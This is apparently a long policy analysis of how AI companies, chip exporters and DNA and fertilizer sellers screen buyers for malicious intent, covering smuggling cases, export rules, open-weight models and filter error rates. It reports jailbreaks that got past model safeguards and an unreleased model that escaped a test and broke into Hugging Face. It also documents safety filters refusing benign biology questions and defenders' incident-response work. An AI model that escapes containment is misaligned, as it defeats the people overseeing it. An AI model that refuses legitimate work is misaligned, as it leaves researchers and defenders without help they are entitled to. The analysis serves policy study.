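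For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), James Byrne and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems used in the war in Ukraine. They found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them from US companies. At least 80 of these kinds were subject to US export controls. Russia may have bought many of the parts years earlier, when the rules were looser, and some are so common that no seller could have linked them to a missile. The study shows that many Western parts reached Russian weapons, but not what share of attempts to obtain them the controls stopped.

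### Smuggled AI chips

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Court cases provide firmer numbers for a small part of the trade. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five federal prosecutions. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up the hardware in four cases and finds that the buyers in each case obtained the chips legally from US suppliers and diverted them later.

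One of the buyers was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a real-estate deal. A real-estate company ordering AI chips is about as clear a red flag as BIS's own example of a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. Other buyers looked more plausible.

In the largest case, Gizmodo reports, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer Super Micro Computer in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names the defendants as Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two associates, Steven Chang and Willy Sun.

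Super Micro's compliance team inspected this buyer in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the inspectors saw nonworking dummies because the real servers had already left for China. One auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the buyer, according to the indictment, as quoted by KEYT. Prosecutors also allege that the group prepared a similar deception for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, and that Sun answered questions there while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

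Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Liaw pleaded not guilty, Chang remains at large, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. If the allegations are true, a company audit and a government inspection both relied on evidence the suspects had arranged.

In another case involving insiders, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over the sale of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They say 74 of the servers reached China, and they called a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure," according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). A senior manager is well placed to know which orders attract questions.

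### What did Nvidia know?

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, concerns a customer that nobody had formally barred. Commerce Department investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Gioino (2026) quotes Nvidia as saying that Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List or the subject of an "is informed" letter.

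Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told congressional committees in a prepared statement on December 1, 2026, that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. After an 11-hour interview with Huang, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted, which is not an admission about Megaspeed specifically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) cautions that public records don't establish illegal diversion. Nobody has announced charges.

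The committee's Republican majority reported that Huang couldn't recall or didn't know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. A chief executive may not know that about one customer, so his answer doesn't settle what the company knew. But the case illustrates a weakness in the system, because Nvidia had the order history, the government had its own suspicions, and it seems that for about a year neither had all the information. OpenAI and the Canadian police were in a similar position before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge.

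### Why checking the buyer isn't enough

An exporter usually checks the company that places the order. If that company resells the product, the check reveals little about the next owner, and the exporter may never learn of the resale.

In a hypothetical example, a chip passes through three companies, each with a 5% chance of diverting it. The chance that none of them diverts it is 0.95³, or about 86%, so about 14% of chips are diverted. If the exporter could vet the first company perfectly, that share would fall only to about 10%. Smugglers make vetting even less effective by choosing a first company that will pass.

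Some chains begin with a sale within the United States, which normally needs no export license. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold some of them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

BIS has tried to extend the checks beyond the immediate buyer. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a license to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig (2026) reports that BIS had to restate this rule in May 2026. In January 2026 BIS began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Under this policy, the Chinese importer must vet its own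 customers, and the exporter must confirm that no barred user will get access to the chips, "even remotely or after the sale" (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Even an exporter that investigates honestly can hardly know what a Chinese data center will do next year.

AI companies face the same problem when a customer resells access to a model, as in the networks that resold Claude. One advantage they have over chip exporters is that the model stays on their servers. Nvidia can't recall a chip that has reached Shenzhen, but Anthropic can read the requests sent to Claude and cut off a reseller's account.

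### Cost and delay

Supporters of export controls reply that a control can work even if some goods get through. Buyers who rely on smugglers have to pay intermediaries, accept goods without a warranty and wait for deliveries that may never come, so they get less for the same money.

Russia's imports support this argument. The KSE Institute, a research group in Kyiv, found that the value of Russia's imports of goods important for weapons in the first ten months of 2023 was only about 10% below its pre-invasion level. But the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters charged Russia 87% more for controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, compared with a rise of 9% for other customers. If Russia had paid that markup on all of these imports, spending 10% less would have bought about half as much (0.9 ÷ 1.87 = 0.48). The calculation is rough because the two studies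 cover different years and suppliers, but it shows that a small fall in the value of trade can hide a large effect.

Cost and delay matter most to someone who needs a lot of a product. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, and a laboratory that gets half as many will probably fall behind. But if a weapon needs only a few ordinary electronic parts, even paying ten times the price for them would add little to its cost. One person misusing an AI model is more like the weapon maker. A poisoner may need only a few hundred answers, so a control that makes each one several times as expensive might not change the plan. The same control could ruin a company that wants to copy the model from millions of answers.

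### Deemed exports

People can also take technology out of a country by learning about it. The US rule on "deemed exports" treats an American company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as having exported it to that person's country. If a chip design company in California would need a license to send a file to a given country, it also needs one before letting an employee from that country open the file in California. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents, people with asylum in the United States, or published information.

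The rule doesn't require anyone to ask what an employee intends. A scientist who fled a hostile government can need a license to read a file while waiting for asylum, but an American who plans to sell that file to the same government doesn't need one. The rule makes more sense as a way to limit what other countries can learn than as a way to identify dishonest people.

Deemed exports traditionally involved someone receiving technology, such as a design or source code. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS also held that a company didn't export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, provided they couldn't download it. Someone who chats with Claude never receives the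 model, so by that reasoning there was no export. The Commerce Department went further in June 2026.

### The Fable and Mythos order

On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable and Mythos, its two newest models at the time. Fable was for the general public and Mythos was for selected organizations. The directive covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

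Anthropic cut off everyone's access to both models that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this was the only way to ensure compliance. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check every user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Its identity checks covered only some users, and a US address doesn't show that someone is a citizen. Many people also used the models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned those companies that they might have to identify foreign nationals among their own employees and contractors. The same article called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular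 frontier model.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, but argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release anything.

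Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the order was still a poor fit for the stated problem. A jailbreak works equally well for an American, so an order limited to foreign nationals would have left American criminals able to exploit the flaw. The order makes more sense if officials mainly feared foreign governments, although those governments' agents could have borrowed or bought an American's account.

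*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a mostly hostile reaction to the order. The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and some people saw the order as punishment. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called it "cartoonish" and pointed out that the same government favored selling advanced chips to China. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic. He argued that by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release, the company had supplied the legal argument for treating it as a weapon.

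The government restored access in stages. In late June it let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved organizations, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports. A few days later, on June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

The US government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reports that Fable would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the weaker Opus 4.8. So the government first restricted who could use the model, but the dispute ended with tighter limits on what the public version would do for anyone. Approved organizations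 got Mythos back first because a company can vet a short list of customers in a few days, but not hundreds of millions of people.

### What nationality reveals about intent

Nationality is a very weak signal of intent. In the earlier example of 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious, suppose 80 million are foreign nationals. If foreigners are no more likely than Americans to be malicious, barring them stops 800 malicious users and almost 80 million honest ones, and the share of malicious users among those who remain is the same as before.

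If foreigners were instead ten times as likely to be malicious, the bar would stop about 976 of the 1,000. But its false-positive rate would be 80%, and it would still exclude about 82,000 honest people for each malicious one, a higher ratio than almost any other screen in use.

The smuggling cases are a useful check because the offense benefits a foreign country. The Justice Department gives every defendant's nationality in three of them.

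| Case | US citizens | Chinese nationals | Taiwanese citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tampa real-estate company | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chips sought for shipment through Thailand | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Half of the ten were Americans. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* and *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* give the nationalities for the Tampa and Thailand cases. The sample is small, and Americans are probably overrepresented because US police can more easily arrest people who live in the United States. But smugglers have good reason to recruit people who would pass a nationality check.

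Nationality and ownership do help show whose orders a person or company may have to follow. A Chinese company may have to hand over technology whatever its managers want, and an employee with family in an authoritarian country may face pressure that colleagues don't. A government that wants to slow a rival's military can reasonably consider this without accusing anyone of bad intentions. But it is a mistake to treat nationality or ownership as evidence of an individual's intent, for example by using nationality to screen for would-be poisoners or hackers.

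### Customer checks at computing providers

A company that can't buy chips can still rent them from a cloud provider. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that these providers check customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The great majority of customers would fall below this threshold, which the government would set and revise as technology changed. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argued that the scheme would be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power and suspend access at any time.

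The government had been moving in this direction for a different reason, to counter malicious hacking. A January 2021 executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out a draft. The main aim was to find out who was behind an account, because hackers rent servers to hide where they are.

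Under the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading model of 2023, reach that threshold.

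Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after it has the chips, and that data centers are counted together if they operate as a linked whole. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

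The rule still depends on what the exporter knows, and the exporter now has to learn about its customer's customers. A data center can do this more easily than a chip seller because it bills the tenants every month, but it may still see only a shell company's name. The Megaspeed dispute began with suspicions about a company that rented out computing power.

Purpose matters in only one part of the remote-access rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. To apply the exemption, someone has to establish that a customer is using the chips to recommend videos and not to train a frontier model. The provider can take the customer's word, as an exporter does when it sees no red flags, or it can monitor what the customer runs, which many businesses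 would resist.

For every other use, the location of the headquarters and the amount of computing power determine whether the controls apply. This is a sensible way to find an organization that wants to build its own frontier model, because it needs a great many chips for months. It doesn't help find a person who wants to misuse an existing model, because several hundred questions to a chatbot use a tiny fraction of the threshold computing power, and the cloud company would see only the AI company's account, not the chatbot's user.

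## What stops a user who has been refused?

A user refused by one AI company can try another, buy access from a reseller or download an open-weight model. Criminologists call it displacement when an offender who meets an obstacle moves to another target, place or method. A refusal therefore prevents harm only if the alternatives are worse, slower or riskier for the user.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 5% chance of success with the best model and a 3% chance with the next-best option. If everyone who is refused switches to that option, refusals cut the expected number of successes by 40%. If four in ten give up and the rest switch, the cut is 64%. If nobody gives up and the alternative is just as good, refusals do not reduce the expected number of successes, though the company may keep a record of the attempts.

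Many ordinary offenders give up when blocked. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. In 26% of their observations, they found displacement, meaning that crime shifted to other places or other types of crime. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't cover. But a refused user can open a second chatbot in a minute, while a burglar who moves to another neighborhood has to learn it first. The finding probably applies better to impulsive users than to someone months into a plan.

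### The alternatives

The easiest option for a refused user is to try another company, and only one has to accept them. Suppose five companies have equally good models and each catches 80% of the malicious users who come to it. If their screens err independently, all five catch the same person with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so a malicious user who tries all five gets through 67% of the time. In practice, companies screen for much the same things, so a user caught by one is more likely than average to be caught by the next. Even so, whether a persistent user gets through depends more on the least strict company with a good enough model than on the strictest.

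A refused user can avoid an identity check by going through a reseller, such as the networks that resold Claude. But the requests still go to the same model, so the developer's content filters still apply, and the developer can close the reseller's accounts.

When someone runs an open-weight model themselves, no company checks their identity, keeps logs or can ban their account. The only remaining barrier is whatever the developer trained the model to refuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government evaluation in which the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not block requests for offensive hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards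 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

The best open models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, which even at half a byte each would take up 1.5 terabytes, the memory of about 19 Nvidia H100 chips. Most people would have to use a company that hosts the model, and that company could screen them. Someone who rents servers and runs the model privately avoids that screening, since a cloud provider doesn't normally inspect what its customers run. Smaller models do run at home, and *Open-weight models*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that these match the frontier within a year or less.

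### How much time screening buys

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model on a combined index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

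Other estimates are mostly longer. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives a British government estimate for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's center for testing AI models, names the older closed models that GLM-5.2 matched when it came out in June.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
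| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK institute, in Semafor, August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap between open and frontier models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so open models may look closer to the frontier than they are. None of these figures is about biology, and a model could catch up in programming long before it could help anyone make a virus.

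If the gap is about six months, screening by the leading companies always withholds the latest six months of progress from the people it stops, but it withholds any one capability for only about six months. A user whom every company refuses in January can run an equivalent model in July.

The delay is most valuable if defenders use it. About five months after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong hacking abilities. The partners had used that time to look for flaws, and any repairs they made will last. In biology, however, five months is too short to develop and distribute most vaccines, and a patient poisoner can wait for a comparable model.

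Repairs also have to reach users. In an October test that Epoch AI lists, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but not yet in an update.

It is hard to tell how much harm open models have done so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. By the end of the month Lambert was less sure, and he reconsidered the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) after a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October." But a disclosure may mean that a defender found the flaw first. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence too, because no company has logs that would link an attack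 to a model running on someone's own servers.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks as a precaution and gave selected security partners access first, a very short version of trusted access. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai defends releasing the weights by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, which restricted programs give mainly to a limited number of organizations.

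### Removing the skill from the model

Moonshot tried a safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing the user. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the training data and to security tasks in the later, trial-and-error stage of training. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general programming tasks.

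Moonshot then compared versions on an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

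The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so most of the skill probably came from learning to program well. Anyone who wants a model that is slightly better at hacking can use DeepSeek's instead, and anyone with the weights can train the model further.

As Maier describes it, Moonshot only wanted to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with an open release. The company said the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Removing data may work better in fields where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from what honest users need.

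### Sharing ban lists

Companies could make displacement harder by telling one another whom they have banned. If the five companies in the earlier example did this, the other four would also refuse a malicious user whom the first one caught. Together they would stop 80% of malicious users instead of 33%.

Feldman and colleagues want providers of biological AI tools to share such lists. They point out that a company may hesitate to ban a paying customer who can move to a competitor. A shared list would remove that worry.

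The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement does not create a shared list of banned people. The closest model for such a list is Lantern, which technology companies have used since 2023 to share details, such as email addresses, of accounts that broke their rules against child exploitation. Its organizers describe these signals as clues for each company to investigate, not as proof.

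Several laws limit how far AI companies can cooperate to stop a user one of them has refused. The US Stored Communications Act generally stops the services it covers from giving the contents of users' messages to other companies, although it is less strict about account records. How it applies to chatbots is unsettled. Competitors who agree to refuse a customer may also violate antitrust law, so sharing facts and letting each company decide for itself is safer. A 2015 US law protects companies that share technical signs of a cyberattack, but it was not written for suspicions about a biologist's questions. It also requires companies to remove unrelated personal information, and Congress let it lapse in October 2025 before extending it temporarily.

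Banks have broader protection under Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act, which lets them share suspicions about money laundering and terrorist financing with one another without being sued. It doesn't cover AI companies. In Europe, a company needs a legal basis to share any personal data, and the rules are stricter for data about criminal offenses.

A shared list also spreads mistakes. Suppose each of the five companies wrongly bans 0.1% of its honest users. An honest person who uses all five has about a 0.5% chance that at least one will ban them. If every company automatically enforces a shared list, that person loses all five services instead of one, and the other four companies may not know enough about the case to correct the mistake.

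A list of banned users shared between AI companies would have to give reasons for each ban. Anthropic bans people for being under 18 or in the wrong country as well as for hacking, so a bare list of names would make a traveler look like a criminal. Most users have never verified their identity, so the entries would often be email addresses and payment details. A serious offender can replace those, but an innocent person who doesn't know about the list will keep using them. Companies could avoid some of the harm to innocent people by sharing the evidence with an expiry date and withdrawing it after a successful appeal. The receiving company would have to do its own review, which takes longer than copying a ban.

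### Buying DNA

An attacker who gets all the advice they want may still need materials, and suppliers can screen too. Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, which most laboratories order from specialized synthesis companies.

Careful DNA synthesis providers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. A vaccine laboratory that orders an influenza gene, for example, may get a phone call before the provider ships the DNA. This combines content screening with intent screening, and limits the expensive customer checks to the small group whose orders match something dangerous. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in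 2009, commit to both kinds of check, but membership is voluntary and providers save money by not screening.

Researchers at MIT published a test of these checks in 2024. With the FBI's approval, they sent disguised orders containing sequence from the 1918 influenza virus to 38 providers, and 36 filled them. That is a very poor result, but the test was narrow. The researchers were trying to get past the screens, so it doesn't show how often providers would catch a careless buyer. It covered only one virus and didn't measure how many honest customers the same providers delay. The providers also shipped DNA, which someone without laboratory skill would struggle to turn into a working virus.

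Even if the result had been reversed and 36 of the 38 sellers had refused, a buyer who tried them in random order would have met 12 refusals on average before finding one of the two that shipped. But refusals can do more than delay a buyer if someone reports them. If each refusal had a 10% chance of leading to a police report, a buyer who met 12 would have a 72% chance of being reported at least once.

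The US government first tried to create that pressure through its own spending. A 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from providers that screen, but it didn't cover buyers with private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan that July called for enforceable screening rules for federally funded institutions and a system for providers to share information about suspicious customers. Broader proposals followed. The European Commission included screening by DNA sellers in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025, and a US Senate bill in early 2026 proposed mandatory screening regardless of who was paying.

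### Buying fertilizer

On July 22, 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then killed 69 more in a shooting at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. He had made the bomb with fertilizer from an agricultural supplier. The order matched his declared purpose because he had registered a farm business.

Norwegian authorities missed a warning about a different purchase, a small quantity of chemicals that Breivik had bought from a company in Poland in late 2010. Customs officials passed his name to the Police Security Service, Norway's domestic intelligence agency, on a list of people who had made such purchases. The service did not follow it up before the attack.

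Norway's official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, concluded in 2012 that with better working methods and a broader focus, the security service could have become aware of Breivik before the attacks. But it found no grounds for saying that the service could and should have prevented them. Breivik's purchase of chemicals from abroad was small, and most people who make such purchases are harmless. It would have been more significant alongside the records of his guns and fertilizer, but nobody connected them. Checking a list of names was also much less work than checking every farmer in Norway.

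Since February 2021, European Union rules have required members of the public to have a license to buy the most restricted explosive precursors, in countries that allow them to buy these at all. Sellers must now ask business customers for proof of identity, their trade and the intended use, and must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Breivik could have proved his identity and trade with genuine documents, and he already had a plausible lie about the intended use.

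## Who is wrongly stopped?

Nearly everyone who asks an AI model about toxins has an honest reason, just as nearly every farmer who buys fertilizer wants to grow crops. Because offenders are so rare, most of the people a screen stops are innocent. How much this harms them depends on what happens next.

### Four kinds of error

The mildest error is switching an honest user to a weaker model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. A user flagged by mistake lost only the extra capability of Fable 5.

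A mistaken flag can either switch the user to another model or leave them with no answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic's own apps switch models by default, but software that other companies build on Claude gets a refusal unless its developers have set up a switch. The filters also check files and web pages that the model reads, so they can stop a user because of something another person wrote.

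Losing an account is much worse, because the user can no longer use the service at all. A mistaken report to the police can be worse still. In 2021 a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police obtained the contents of the account and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator couldn't reach him to say so, because he had lost his email address and phone number along with the account. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google still refused to restore the account.

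Suppose, using invented numbers, that a switch does 1 unit of harm to an honest user, a blocked answer 2, a lost account 100 and a police report 1,000. The table shows how many mistakes of each kind would do 10,000 units of harm.

| Error | Harm per mistake | Mistakes per million users |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a weaker model | 1 | 10,000 |
| Blocked answer | 2 | 5,000 |
| Lost account | 100 | 100 |
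| Mistaken police report | 1,000 | 10 |

A company might accept more total harm from mistaken police reports than from mistaken switches, because a report can save a life. But a mistaken report can lead to a police search that nobody can undo, while a user can get around a mistaken switch in a minute.

### What the published rates measure

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published the share of honest users it stops, which would be the most useful figure. Most of the figures from 2026 are shares of requests or sessions, not users, and most count every intervention, mistaken or not.

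*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filter against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The researchers ran the new filter without letting it block anyone. Fable 5 launched with much broader filters, which Anthropic said would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

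*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test from June, measured only how often Fable 5's filters blocked harmless questions. The tester gave the model 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filters blocked 43 (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The filters blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, along with 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. They blocked none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

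The 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user was blocked. With only 15 questions per subject, filters that wrongly blocked 20% of computer security questions would still let all 15 through about one time in 28. But the result for high-school biology is too extreme to be chance, and Anthropic doesn't dispute it. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The test came before the August update that cut biology switches by about 85%.

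ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* gives the latest figure for cybersecurity, a 60% reduction in false positives in September. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Code users can expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session" than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Interventions include correct ones, so this figure doesn't measure false positives alone, and readers can't calculate the new rate without the original one.

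| Safeguard | Published figure | Share of what | Counts only mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons filter, January | 0.05% | Real traffic | No |
| Fable 5 at launch, June | Under 5% | Sessions | No |
| Outside test of Fable 5, June | 36% | Harmless exam questions | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 hacking filters, September | About 60% lower than Fable 5 | Interventions per Claude Code session | No |

Anthropic's September system card also compares block rates on defensive coding. The company used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions from real hacking-related traffic from older models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but its safety overview gives no rate.

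Filters that trigger rarely on average can still trigger very often for some people. If biologists and security workers accounted for 4% of Fable 5's sessions, the filters could have interrupted every one of those sessions and still triggered in less than 5% of all sessions.

Anthropic also uses the term "false positive" more narrowly than it is used in intent screening. The system card defines false positives as uses the filter isn't intended to block. If Fable's filter catches a vaccine researcher's virology question, it has worked as designed, so Anthropic wouldn't count this as a false positive. A screen for malicious intent would, because the researcher has no malicious intent.

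### Blocked defenders

Security workers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." The exam questions suggest that not every mention of security triggered the filters, but answering a multiple-choice question is very different from doing security work.

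The most serious case came in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's responders had 17,600 intrusion logs to examine. Claude Opus and Fable largely refused to analyze the attack, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). The responders said the safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one." They moved the work to an open-weight model on their own servers.

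At least some of those refusals were probably mistakes under Anthropic's own definition. When Anthropic explained Fable 5's hacking filters, it listed incident response and reverse engineering malware among the benign uses the filters weren't meant to block.

David Bianco, a researcher at the security company Cisco Talos, calls the time that defenders lose this way a "safety penalty." *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that attackers avoid it because they can choose models that don't refuse. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting them is its business, and most companies would find that much harder. Bianco's employer sells security services, and a few incidents aren't enough to establish how common the problem is. Security teams could find out by counting refusals, as Bianco recommends.

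Small businesses run into the same filters. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to their own product. Claude found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer could have applied for verified access, but objected to waiting several days, handing over ID and accepting data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

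Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's filters also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. If someone gets slightly past the filters, they reach only this low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

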